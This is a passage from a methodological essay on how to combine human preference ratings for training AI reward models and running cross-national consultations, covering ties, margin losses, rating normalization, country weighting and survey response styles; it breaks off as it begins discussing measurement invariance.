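Real votes confirm that ties carry information about closeness. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analyzed Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, and 21.1% among those pairs whose win rate was within 10 percentage points of even. For a fairly close pair, counting each tie as half a win for each model, instead of discarding it, reduced the winner's lead over an even split from 13.3 points to 10.5 and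 raised the number of votes needed to detect that lead from 186 to 300. Half wins always pull results toward 50%, so a smaller lead was expected. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 8.2 points for what seems to be the same 13.3-point figure.

The evidence from training is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that near-ties no longer harmed translation or summarization when either tie model was used in training. Liu and colleagues had two language models label ties in a dataset of over 160,000 pairs, and found that training with the tie model helped more as the share of ties grew. Neither experiment used ties that people had labeled. In *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict what happens in simple simulated environments, dropping ties instead of labeling them 0.5 had small, inconsistent effects. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple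 ML algorithms* (2022) compared ways of handling ties in benchmark results and found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than the simpler methods, a result it describes as unexpected. A tie model adds an assumption, and probably isn't worth using unless the developer has checked that it fits the data.

### Keeping the margin

Some datasets record strength of preference directly, with labels such as "slightly better". A developer who has ratings can create similar labels by sorting the margins between them into bands. The edges of the bands are additional thresholds, and they too depend on how participants use the scale.

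*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to use such labels. The table gives each one's loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimize, for one pair. Here d is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other, and F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

| Method | Loss | Values for "significantly better", "better" and "slightly better" |
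|---|---|---|
| Margin term | −log F(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Weighted loss | −m × log F(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p × log F(d) − (1 − p) × log F(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 |

Meta experimented with the margin term for Llama 2 in 2023. With the margin, a "significantly better" response needs a reward 3 points higher than the other response's to incur the same loss that equal rewards would incur without it. The weighted loss adds no such offset, but it gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one. With either method, training on a single pair would keep widening the gap between the two rewards indefinitely, though more and more slowly. A soft label sets a definite target for the gap of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the label assigns to the preferred response being better. This target is 2.94 for "significantly better", 1.73 for "better" and 1.10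 for "slightly better".

Developers choose all these numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues propose an ordinal model in which an annotator's label depends on where a noisy reward difference falls among several cut-points. They learn the cut-points along with the rewards. If the only labels are win, tie and loss, and the cut-points are symmetric, this is Rao and Kupper's model.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models as reward models on two datasets with seven levels of preference, and tested each on two benchmarks. The ordinal model with symmetric cut-points had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations, which is encouraging but not decisive. It was more clearly ahead at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test pairs, it came within one level of the annotator's label 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the older methods after the team had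 fitted cut-points to their rewards.

They also report that in one comparison, the ordinal model made 282 errors and a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433, while the average reward difference in the wrong direction was 0.50 for the ordinal model and 3.83 for the other. The reward differences are hard to compare because each model has its own reward scale. The ordinal model's training penalizes large cut-points, which may compress all its rewards.

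One of their tests comes close to testing the effect of response styles. Shifting the training labels by one level, even for every pair, left the RewardBench average between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. They explain that the learned cut-points absorb systematic bias. But all annotators share the same cut-points, which can therefore absorb a habit that everyone has but not differences between annotators.

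### What an extreme responder does to the reward

Eva, another invented participant, usually rates at the ends of the scale. She gives R 100 and Q 0, while Ben gives Q 55 and R 50. Suppose their opposing preferences are equally strong and the gaps between their scores differ only because they use the scale differently, so the two responses deserve equal rewards. The developer labels Eva's preference "significantly better" and Ben's "slightly better". The table shows how much higher R's reward would be than Q's if the reward model learned only from these two people.

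| What the developer uses | R's lead over Q in the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Order only | 0 |
| Threshold of 5 points, ties discarded | grows without limit |
| Threshold of 5 points, half a win each | 1.10 |
| Threshold of 5 points, Rao–Kupper model (θ = 3) | 1.27 |
| Margin term | 1.00 |
| Weighted loss | 1.10 |
| Soft labels | 0.41 |
| Ordinal model with cut-points at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 on each side | 1.21 |
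| Regression on the scores | 47.5 points out of 100 |

Of these methods, only using the order of the scores treats Eva and Ben equally. The threshold turns Ben's preference into a tie, and if the developer discards ties, only Eva's preference remains. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1.10 predicts that three people in four prefer R, although the two participants are evenly split. Among the methods that use the strength of a preference, soft labels distort the result least, because even the strongest label is only 0.95 and Ben's still counts as 0.75 in the other direction. Regression gives Q the average of 0 and 55 and R the average of 100 and 50, so nearly all of the gap comes from Eva's scores.

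If Eva really cares much more than Ben, the developer may want R to lead, and that is the usual reason for keeping margins. In a large dataset, extreme responders on opposite sides would partly cancel out, unless extreme responding were more common in a country whose people also tended to prefer R.

Extreme responding can also erase differences. If Eva likes both P and R and gives each 100, the developer records a tie even if she prefers one. Modeling the tie, or counting it as half a win for each, then pulls their rewards together, while her ratings of 0 and 100 push other rewards apart.

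One possible remedy is to compare the strength of preferences only within the same person. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort each annotator's comparisons by strength and train the reward model to give the stronger ones larger reward differences. When an annotator has provided only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so Eva's and Ben's preferences would cancel out.

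Their simulations used response times to measure the strength of preferences, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference, and gave each group of simulated annotators its own speed. Regression on the raw times did worse than a Bradley–Terry model that ignored them. Ranking the times within each group did better, matching the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. A group's speed multiplies its response times much as a participant's tendency to spread out her ratings multiplies the margins between them, so regression on raw ratings could fail in the same way.

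With real annotators, the benefit was much less clear. In a dataset from 227 crowdworkers who had marked each preference as slight or clear, ranking within annotators improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by a statistically insignificant 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.414). Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points. But agreement shows how many people share a preference, not how strongly they hold it, so it would be a poor substitute for margins in a consultation on matters where countries disagree.

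## How a normalization sets each participant's weight

When a developer adds up ratings from several people, the normalization also sets how far each person can move the total. Suppose a consultation shows only P and R. Ana rates P at 90 and R at 50. Two new participants, Dina and Emil, both rate P at 50 and R at 60.

| Method | P | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw ratings | 190 | 170 | P |
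| Sum after mean-centering | 10 | −10 | P |
| Sum after min-max rescaling | 1 | 2 | R |
| Sum of within-person z-scores | −0.71 | 0.71 | R |
| Majority comparison | 1 | 2 | R |

Let d be a participant's margin in favor of P, which is 40 for Ana and −10 each for Dina and Emil. The group chooses P if the sum of w × d over all participants is positive, where w is each person's weight. Raw ratings and centered ratings give everyone a weight of 1, so Ana's margin outweighs the other two together. Z-scores set w to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the person's ratings, and min-max rescaling sets it to 1 divided by their range. A majority vote sets w to 1 divided by the absolute value of d.

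With only two responses, the last three weights are proportional to one another, so normalizing amounts to taking a vote. PRISM participants rated just two replies in every turn after the first, so a researcher who normalized each turn separately would be taking a vote in all of those turns.

### The argument for equal range

Economists call the sum of min-max scores relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived it from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had shown that no rule for combining people's rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's choice between P and R to depend only on people's opinions about P and R. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the part of this condition that stops the group from responding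 to how strongly people feel.

The theory measures strength of feeling with gambles. A response has a utility of 0.7 for Ana if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of her favorite response and a 30% chance of her least favorite. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both evaluate gambles consistently, and society respects unanimous preferences, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem doesn't specify the weights.

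In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) derive equal weights by adding three axioms. Under separability, the trade-off between two people's interests depends only on those two people's preferences, so nobody gets extra weight for having unusual views. Under invariance, the trade-off stays the same when people change their minds about redundant options, meaning options that everyone considers equivalent to some gamble over the others. Given enough variety in preferences, this prevents society from giving people less weight for what it considers bad taste. Anonymity then makes everyone's weight the same. Börgers and Choo offer these axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and don't argue that anyone should accept them.

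In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) argue on ethical grounds that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society should be indifferent too. Adding this condition to Harsanyi's gives relative utilitarianism, provided that strength is measured as a share of the distance between a person's own worst and best options. They accept that this treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't, and they defend it as an ethical principle.

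The theorems support min-max rescaling of slider ratings only if the ratings increase linearly with these gamble-based utilities. PRISM's slider task didn't involve gambles, so its ratings can't be used to test this.

### The argument for equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) use a principle of equal say to argue for dividing by the standard deviation. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct and wants to weigh the theories fairly, but they expect the arguments to apply also to comparisons between people.

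One way to define a participant's weight is by how far her ratings are from complete indifference, where all ratings are equal. Ana's ratings, plotted as the point (90, 50), are 28.3 units from the nearest point with equal ratings, (70, 70). Dina's ratings, (50, 60), are only 7.1 units from (55, 55). For any given number of responses, this straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing it across participants produces z-scores. If distance instead means the largest difference in any one rating, the same argument supports equalizing the range. If it means the sum of the absolute differences, the argument supports equalizing the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure.

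Their second argument is based on voting power, the chance that a vote decides the outcome. Equalizing that chance means equalizing the average absolute difference between a voter's ratings of two randomly chosen options. If voting power also includes how much the voter gains when her vote is decisive, variance normalization is the method that equalizes it. They think this version is more natural, and tentatively prefer variance normalization because it's the only method both arguments can support.

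The choice between min-max rescaling and z-scores matters when participants distribute their ratings differently. Suppose one participant rates five responses 0 and five 100, while another rates one 0, one 100 and eight 50. Min-max rescaling changes both participants' ratings by the same factor. Z-scores reduce the first participant's margins by more than half relative to the second's, because the first participant's standard deviation is 2.2 times as large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this an advantage of z-scores, since equal ranges give too much influence to people who sort nearly everything into two groups.

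Amartya Sen doubted that setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1 was uniquely fair. He pointed out that one could just as well set the worst to 0 and make each person's scores add up to 1. Under this rule, with five responses, a person who loves one and is indifferent among the rest has a margin of 1 between their best and worst scores, while a person who hates one and is indifferent among the rest has a margin of only 0.25. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Sen's alternative because it treats such mirror-image opinions differently.

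### Small differences and extra options

Both normalizations amplify tiny differences, so a participant who rates P at 50 and R at 51 moves the result as much as Ana does. Lowering R to 50 would remove that participant's influence, and lowering it to 49 would give them a full vote for P.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss a choice between two options. In the first, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies. In the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scale runs only from the worse of these two options to the better, the first option wins by four to one. Peitler and Schlag then widen the scale to include possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies. If the extra toy is worth a thousandth of that wider scale, the second option wins easily.

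Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove one theorem for scaling to the options on offer and another for scaling to every possible option, so the axioms alone don't determine which to use. They prefer scaling to every possible option, partly because scaling only to those on offer can't reflect that someone has little at stake in a particular decision. Scaling only to the options on offer can also produce a cycle. If three participants rank the responses P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, and a researcher normalizes one pair at a time, P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

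The drawback of a wider scale is that options nobody wants can change the result. Suppose the consultation adds a response S, and Ana rates it 40 while Dina and Emil each rate it 10.

| | P | R | S | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Dina | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Emil | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

All three now have the same range and the same standard deviation, so both normalizations weight them equally and P wins, even though everyone likes S least and nobody's opinion of P or R has changed. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this weakness of 0-to-1 scaling in 1951. Dhillon and Mertens quote an argument that some dependence on other options is unavoidable, because people's preferences can show that one person cares more than another about P and R only through how each of them compares P and R with other things.

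Dina and Emil could also exploit S. If they rated it at 50 instead of 10, their ranges would shrink to 10 points and R would win again. The organizers have even more control, since they choose what to show. Peitler and Schlag warn that, under a related theory, a planner who may pick the reference set freely could justify almost any decision.

Using ranks doesn't avoid the problem. The Borda rule gives an option a point for each option ranked below it. Tarsney (2019) objects that this seems to turn orderings into quantities and that the results depend on how one divides up the options. Suppose the consultation shows P, R and two slightly worse copies of P. Ana ranks R last, and Dina and Emil rank it first. P gets 3 points from Ana and 2 from each of the others, for a total of 7, while R gets 6. Bradley–Terry rewards fitted to all these pairs would also put P first, because the model ranks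 responses by total wins when every pair is compared equally often. R still wins only in a direct vote between P and R. Several similar replies from one AI model could have the same effect in a real consultation.

### The case for raw scores

If P matters much more to Ana than R matters to Dina and Emil, perhaps because the question concerns an illness she has, it seems wrong to give her the same weight as each of them. Raw ratings preserve this difference if people use the scale in the same way. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first person, but a rule that ignores the scale of people's valuations treats this case the same as one in which both value it at $50.

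Dollars allow the comparison because they are a common unit, though what someone would pay also depends on her wealth. Points on a slider are not a common unit of feeling. Neither are utilities, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain. Karni and Weymark mention one possible common unit, the smallest difference a person can notice, which Francis Edgeworth used in 1881. But this unit would give more weight to people who make finer distinctions.

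Some of Ana's 40 points probably reflect stronger feeling, since two people's use of a scale rarely differs by a factor of four. But summing the raw ratings counts the whole difference as stronger feeling.

Raw sums also reward exaggeration. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, lists this among the usual reasons for normalizing, along with the idea that everyone should have an equal vote. A slider limits exaggeration because nobody can go beyond its ends. Adding up ratings on a fixed scale is an established voting method called range voting. Anyone can use the full scale, and a person who doesn't gives up some influence. This method is easier to defend if participants know how the organizers will use their ratings. Dina and Emil may have rated R at 60 without knowing that a rating of 90 would have made it win.

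### Comparisons, participants and countries

Even when everyone's ratings have the same spread, a participant who contributes more comparisons can count for more, and so can a country with more participants. Suppose P and R are now two AI models that people compare over several conversations. Everyone in country A prefers P, and everyone in country B prefers R.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
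| Participants | 300 | 100 |
| Comparisons per participant | 2 | 9 |
| Average margin | 10 points | 20 points |
| Population | 20 million | 80 million |

Participants in A might contribute fewer comparisons because they had shorter conversations, or because a tie threshold removed more of their pairs. The next table shows each country's share of the total weight.

| What the researcher adds up | A | B | Winner |
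|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per participant | 75% | 25% | P |
| Each participant's average margin | 60% | 40% | P |
| One vote per comparison | 40% | 60% | R |
| The margin of every comparison | 25% | 75% | R |
| One vote per country | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| One vote per inhabitant | 20% | 80% | R |

Equalizing the average margins would raise A's share from 60% to 75% if each participant counts once, and from 25% to 40% if each comparison counts once. The gap between the two cases would stay at 35 percentage points. To remove it, the researcher has to divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons that participant contributed.

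Weighting by population reduces precision. Each participant in A represents about 67,000 people and each participant in B represents 800,000, so a participant in B counts twelve times as much. By the usual approximation, the 400 participants then give a result only as precise as 153 equally weighted participants would. The result also depends heavily on whether the 100 participants in B are typical of their country.

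In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues set a minimum of 300 participants each for samples meant to represent the United Kingdom and the United States, and acknowledge that including these samples biases the dataset toward those two countries. In other countries, they set quotas to give each world region similar representation. To rank models, they used opening turns from a subset of 1,246 people with equal numbers of each type of conversation. This keeps the number of comparisons per person fairly even, although some people saw fewer than four replies.

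The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. One model was four places lower among Americans than overall, another was seven places lower in Asia, and a third was seven places higher in Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, a different balance of countries could have produced a different overall order.

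### What a consultation would have to publish

Leaving the ratings unnormalized also sets weights, so there is no neutral default. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that any normalization that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't just follow one person depends on irrelevant options and can reward lying. The post also says that their joint search for a principled method failed in a certain sense, a less confident verdict than the published paper's.

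A consultation can still let others challenge its choice, but it would have to publish the formula and say which responses it used to calculate each person's mean and spread, since adding S changed the winner. It should also explain how it treated participants who gave everything the same rating. For each country, it should report the number of participants, the comparisons they contributed, any population weights, and the country's resulting share of the total weight.

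The organizers should give their reason for normalizing, because each reason is open to different objections. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons. An organizer might believe that people's strongest preferences are equally strong, which evidence could contradict. She might accept that they differ in strength but want to stop people with very intense preferences from dominating, which is a view about fairness. Or she might think there is no true answer about whose preferences are stronger and want a workable compromise, in which case critics can propose a better one.

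It would help if the organizers announced the method before collecting any ratings, so that nobody could choose it for its result, and then published the outcome under several alternative methods. If P wins under all of them, the choice of weights matters little. Kirk and colleagues recommend openness about individual disagreements before anyone aggregates them, and they released PRISM's ratings with pseudonymous participant IDs, which lets others recalculate the results with different weights. With the same information about the vote on P and R, Ana could see that R won only because the organizers divided by each person's spread, and could argue that her 40 points should have counted in full.

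## What cross-national surveys show about response styles

Response styles distort comparisons between countries only if they are more common in some countries than in others. Survey researchers have studied such differences for decades, mostly with questions about work, school, products and personality.

### How researchers measure a habit

One way to detect acquiescence is to ask about both sides of an issue and see how often people agree with both.

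Suppose a participant leans t points toward AI on a five-point scale and adds q points to every answer because she tends to agree. She rates a statement in favor of AI at 3 + q + t and a statement against it at 3 + q − t. If a share p of the statements are in favor, her average rating is

3 + q + (2p − 1) × t.

When half the statements favor AI and half oppose it, a participant's opinion cancels out and her average shows only her acquiescence, or tendency to agree. When eight out of ten are favorable, 60% of her opinion remains in the average. On a scale with a midpoint of 3, a participant with no view who adds 0.6 points to every answer then averages 3.6. A participant who leans one full point toward AI and adds nothing also averages 3.6, so a plain average doesn't separate acquiescence from opinion. PRISM's slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" has the same problem, because a rating of quality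 has no reversed version.

Balanced statements help only if they are real opposites. For example, someone can sincerely agree both that an assistant should be careful with medical questions and that it should answer them fully.

Researchers can also average over many questions on unrelated topics, so that no single opinion dominates. If a person's opinions on the topics are independent and vary by about one point, they add noise of about 0.45 points to an average of five questions, but only 0.14 to an average of fifty. This works better for comparing individuals than countries. If most people in a country approve of many of the items, their approval looks like acquiescence, and surveying more people there doesn't help.

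Extreme responding is usually measured by the share of answers at the two ends of the scale, but that share also rises when people have strong opinions. De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, replaced such counts with a statistical model of how an underlying tendency produces each answer. The model did better than the traditional procedures in simulations, and they applied it to 12,506 consumers in 26 countries. He, Chung and Van De Vijver, in *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction Procedures*, also used overclaiming (claiming to know things that don't exist) in data on students from 64 countries.

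*Toward a unification of acquiescent, extreme, and midpoint response styles* (2014) combined eight multicountry surveys and found one general factor linking the response-style indices, both among individuals and among countries, with extreme responding at its positive end. The indices are related partly because an answer at the end of the scale can't also be at the midpoint. Extreme responding and acquiescence will tend to rise together if "strongly agree" counts as acquiescence, and to move in opposite directions if only "agree" counts.

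### How much countries differ

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, gave 57 seven-point items about school and daily life to representative samples of eleventh-graders in six metropolitan areas. The table shows how many of the 57 answers, on average, fell at the midpoint or at either end, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Students in | Number of students | Midpoint answers | Endpoint answers |
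|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai, Japan | 944 | 17.0 (7.5) | 13.0 (9.7) |
| Taipei, Taiwan | 1,357 | 15.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (8.2) |
| Edmonton and Calgary, Canada | 687 | 12.7 (4.9) | 12.9 (7.4) |
| Minneapolis area and Fairfax County, US | 2,174 | 11.7 (5.5) | 15.0 (8.0) |

These results imply that differences between the four groups accounted for about 10% of the variation in midpoint use and about 2% in endpoint use. The rest was variation among students in the same group. Even the two groups furthest apart in the table, the Sendai and American students in midpoint use, overlapped a great deal. If the counts were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen American student would have used the midpoint more than a randomly chosen Sendai student about 28% of the time. A person's country is therefore a weak guide to how that person uses a scale.

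Response styles can bias country averages even when only a small share of their variance lies between countries. Suppose that share is 10% and a consultation recruits 300 people in each country. A typical country's average style then differs from the overall average by about 0.32 standard deviations, while the sampling error of the country's average is only about 0.055. Recruiting more people reduces the sampling error but not the difference in style.

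Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, used large, representative samples of consumers in 11 European Union countries. They examined five response styles, including tendencies to disagree and to answer carelessly or at random, and discussed how each biases scores and the correlations between them. The bias depends on both the question and the person. If extreme responding increases every distance from the midpoint by half, an average of 3 on a five-point scale stays at 3, but an average of 4 becomes 4.5. Extreme responders would therefore raise the average for an AI response that most people like and lower it for one that most people dislike.

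Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, analyzed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarizes Anne-Wil Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries. Both research teams looked for national characteristics that might explain differences in response styles. One of the main candidates was power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. Johnson and colleagues found less acquiescence in countries with greater power distance, and Harzing found more. Such conflicts aren't surprising, because a correlation with a national characteristic has only as many data points as there are countries, however many people answer the questionnaire.

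Harzing's results also show that region is a poor guide to scale use. Respondents in Russia and Poland disagreed often and rarely used the midpoint, while those in Bulgaria and Lithuania did the reverse. Acquiescence was the lowest in the study in Japan but moderate in China and Hong Kong. Ethnic Chinese respondents in Malaysia generally fell between Malay respondents and respondents in China and Hong Kong. They differed significantly from Malay respondents, so a single correction for Malaysia would fit neither group well.

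### Education, age and the way the survey is run

Some differences that look national may come from who answers and under what conditions. *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) examined answers from 152,514 adults in 22 countries to questions about facts rather than attitudes. It found a general response style even in these answers, with extreme responding at one end and midpoint and acquiescent responding at the other. The style was less extreme among men, people with more education or better literacy, and people in more developed countries. It was more extreme when a third person was present or there was background noise. Factual answers can also differ for real reasons, but the pattern across countries resembled the one an earlier study had found for attitudes and self-evaluations.

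*Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) reviews earlier research and finds that age and gender have inconsistent effects on extreme responding, whereas education, occupational status and intelligence seem to reduce it.

Response styles also vary with the survey's format and language. *Response Styles and how to Correct them* reports that the same questionnaire produced different response styles on paper, by telephone and online. Harzing found that people gave more middle answers to a questionnaire in English than to one in their native language. If a consultation recruits graduates online in one country and interviews a cross-section of the public in another, the two samples may therefore use the scale differently for reasons that have little to do with culture. Standardizing by country would hide this difference without showing its cause.

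A correction may also fail to carry over from one kind of question to another. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras, 2006) varied the question format and found that differences in response style between nationalities were not stable. An index built from agree–disagree statements might therefore be a poor basis for adjusting slider ratings of AI responses, even if the same people provided both.

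### Whether to correct

Researchers who treat response styles as error can point to cases where ratings conflict with other evidence. *Response Styles In Rating Scales* compared six European countries using representative samples from marketing studies. Acquiescence and extreme responding were both more common in the Mediterranean countries than in the northwestern ones. Ratings in the Mediterranean countries also didn't match national consumer statistics or respondents' reports of their own behavior, a mismatch that real differences in opinion would not easily explain.

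Others see response styles as partly a way of communicating or an expression of character. *Response Styles and Personality Traits* cites research that links extreme responding to decisiveness, extroversion and conscientiousness, but also to simplistic thinking. In their 1995 study, Chen, Lee and Stevenson found that students who valued individualism more used the ends of the scale slightly more often, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24 in the three groups they tested. Confidence may matter too, since Harzing and her colleagues found in a later study that people who had learned more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about typical behavior in each. Similarly, someone who gives an AI response the lowest rating may know enough about the subject to recognize a bad mistake.

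Correcting for response style removes more real opinion when opinion and style are more closely correlated. A common method predicts each person's rating from an index of response style and keeps only the part the index doesn't predict. If people's real opinions correlate with the index at r, this also removes a share r² of the variation in those opinions. The loss is about 6% for a correlation of 0.24 and 25% for a correlation of 0.5.

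The best test of a correction is whether the adjusted scores agree better with something outside the survey. Most studies test only whether correction changes the results, which is easier. Chen, Lee and Stevenson first merged the three answers on each side of the midpoint, which removes extreme responding, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. Their measure of the difference between the four groups averaged 0.20 before correction, 0.22 after the first step and 0.20 after the second. They call it eta-squared, the share of variation that lies between groups, but the values look too high for the differences in means they report. That doesn't affect the comparison. The correction mattered more where the groups were already similar. Canadian and American students differed significantly on 27 items before correction and 16 after. Neither step removes acquiescence, however, because a person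 who disagrees but answers "agree" out of habit is still on the wrong side of the midpoint.

In *Report on Social Desirability, Midpoint and Extreme Responding in TALIS 2013*, van de Vijver and He examined 17 measures of work and attitudes among 76,887 teachers in 18 countries. The general response style they measured was more closely related to job satisfaction and to teachers' confidence in their own effectiveness than to the other measures. They interpret this style as a tendency to amplify or moderate what one says. Correcting for it had negligible effects on the differences between countries, and they saw no sign that the correction made the comparisons more valid.

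Conscientiousness is the main case in which correcting for response styles seems to have helped. Countries' average self-ratings on this trait have long puzzled researchers. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* found that these averages were not strongly related to behavioral and demographic predictors of conscientiousness, although the predictors correlated strongly with people's perceptions of national character. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* found that correcting for response styles changed both the countries' ranking and its relationship to outside criteria, and concluded that response styles may explain part of the puzzle.

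In *On enhancing the cross-cultural comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures*, He, van de Vijver and their colleagues then compared several corrections among university students in 16 countries. Only adjusting for directly measured response styles appeared to bring countries' conscientiousness scores closer to outside criteria. Ipsatization, the within-person standardization described earlier, made answers to related questions less consistent with one another. They advise against applying any of the procedures uncritically. With only 16 countries, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.8, so an apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

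The case for correcting response styles is therefore weaker than the case that they exist. Researchers who measure these styles directly can at least report country comparisons with and without the adjustment. If the results disagree, only outside evidence can show which is better, and consultations about how AI should behave rarely have such evidence.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbors

Even when people use a rating scale the same way, their answers can be hard to compare across countries because the question doesn't specify a standard of comparison. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*. Their example is height. If men average 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a 5'9" man in the first may call himself tall while a 5'11" man in the second calls himself short.

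Heine and colleagues studied the effect with a questionnaire on independence and interdependence (giving weight to relationships and obligations to others). Fourteen specialists on Japan, none of them psychologists, judged every interdependence item more typical of Japanese people and every independence item more typical of North Americans. But when the researchers reviewed 76 published comparisons of East Asians and North Americans on such scales, only 42 went in the direction most theories predict, which is no better than chance.

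They then recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, since both groups knew the other country well enough to compare themselves with people there. The expected pattern was weak with the usual wording (eta-squared of 0.03) but stronger when participants compared themselves with people from the other country (0.31). When they compared themselves with people from their own country, the pattern reversed, perhaps because people who live abroad are not typical of their home country.

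These results could also reflect stereotypes that the participants and the specialists shared. Critics had already argued that the questionnaires were right and the common view of Japan was outdated. Heine and colleagues therefore pooled earlier data collected without mentioning a comparison group. The expected pattern appeared between Canadians of European and Asian descent, and between Japanese students who had and hadn't spent time in a Western country, but not between Canada and Japan, where it should have been largest. Canadians scored higher than Japanese participants on both independence and interdependence. Comparison with local norms doesn't readily explain that, but a greater tendency among Canadians to agree with statements would, so response style may also have affected the scores.

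Experiments suggest that changing the answer format won't stop people from rating others relative to a comparison group. In *How are personality judgments made?*, participants judged people's personalities by how they compared with others in a group, whether they used a seven-point scale, allocated 990 points, or chose between two answers. In simulated workplaces, the comparison group even affected the size of the bonuses participants gave.

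The preprint *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* argues that the effect is much less of a threat. It compares people's ratings of their own social and economic status with their country's wealth in three large international datasets. By its reasoning, the two should be unrelated if everyone compared themselves only with their compatriots. But people in richer countries consistently rated themselves higher, and the preprint concludes that most people understand a label such as "middle class" in the same way everywhere.

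That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose people answer according to u − λ × g, where u is their own position, g is their country's true average, and λ is the weight they give to the local standard. The country's average answer is then (1 − λ) × g. When λ is 1, the differences between countries disappear, but when λ is 0.5, they only shrink by half, and the average answers still correlate perfectly with the true averages. The preprint's results count against a λ of 1, but Heine and colleagues never claimed that people answer only by comparing themselves with others. Wealth may also be a favorable case, since people can see from films and news how others live, while few know how independent the average Canadian feels.

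For judgments of AI, the effect seems most likely when a question asks about the participant herself or uses a vague standard. Participants rating "I am careful about what I tell a chatbot" may compare themselves with friends and colleagues. A participant's rating of how polite or helpful a reply is may depend on what she is used to. If AI models usually work badly in her language, she might rate an ordinary reply near "Perfect", while someone used to better ones might rate it in the middle. Subtracting each country's average would not recover the difference in quality, because the original ratings don't reflect it.

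The effect matters much less when one person compares two replies to the same message, because she will probably judge both by the same standard. It should also be weaker for statements about specific conduct, such as whether an assistant should tell a user's employer about a suspected theft. Organizers who need ratings can name the standard in the question, for example by asking whether a reply was more useful than one from a human expert. But they would first have to check that participants in every country have a similar expert in mind.

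## Tests of whether a scale measures the same thing in each country

When a survey measures an attitude with several statements, researchers can test the answers for measurement invariance, which means checking whether each statement works the same way in every country. If people in one country are more favorable to AI than people in another, they should give more favorable answers to all the statements. If they do so on only one, that statement may work differently there.

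### The equation and its levels

The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. The factor is the unobserved attitude, and "confirmatory" means that the researcher decides in advance which statements measure it. For each statement in each country, the model is

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error.

The intercept is the expected answer of a person whose attitude is zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer changes when the attitude rises by one unit. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for a participant's offset and stretch. But an offset shifts all of one person's ratings, whereas an intercept applies to a single statement and is shared by everyone in the country. Attitudes have no natural zero or unit, so the researcher sets them, for instance by giving one country an average attitude of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

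Researchers then require more and more of the model to be equal across countries.

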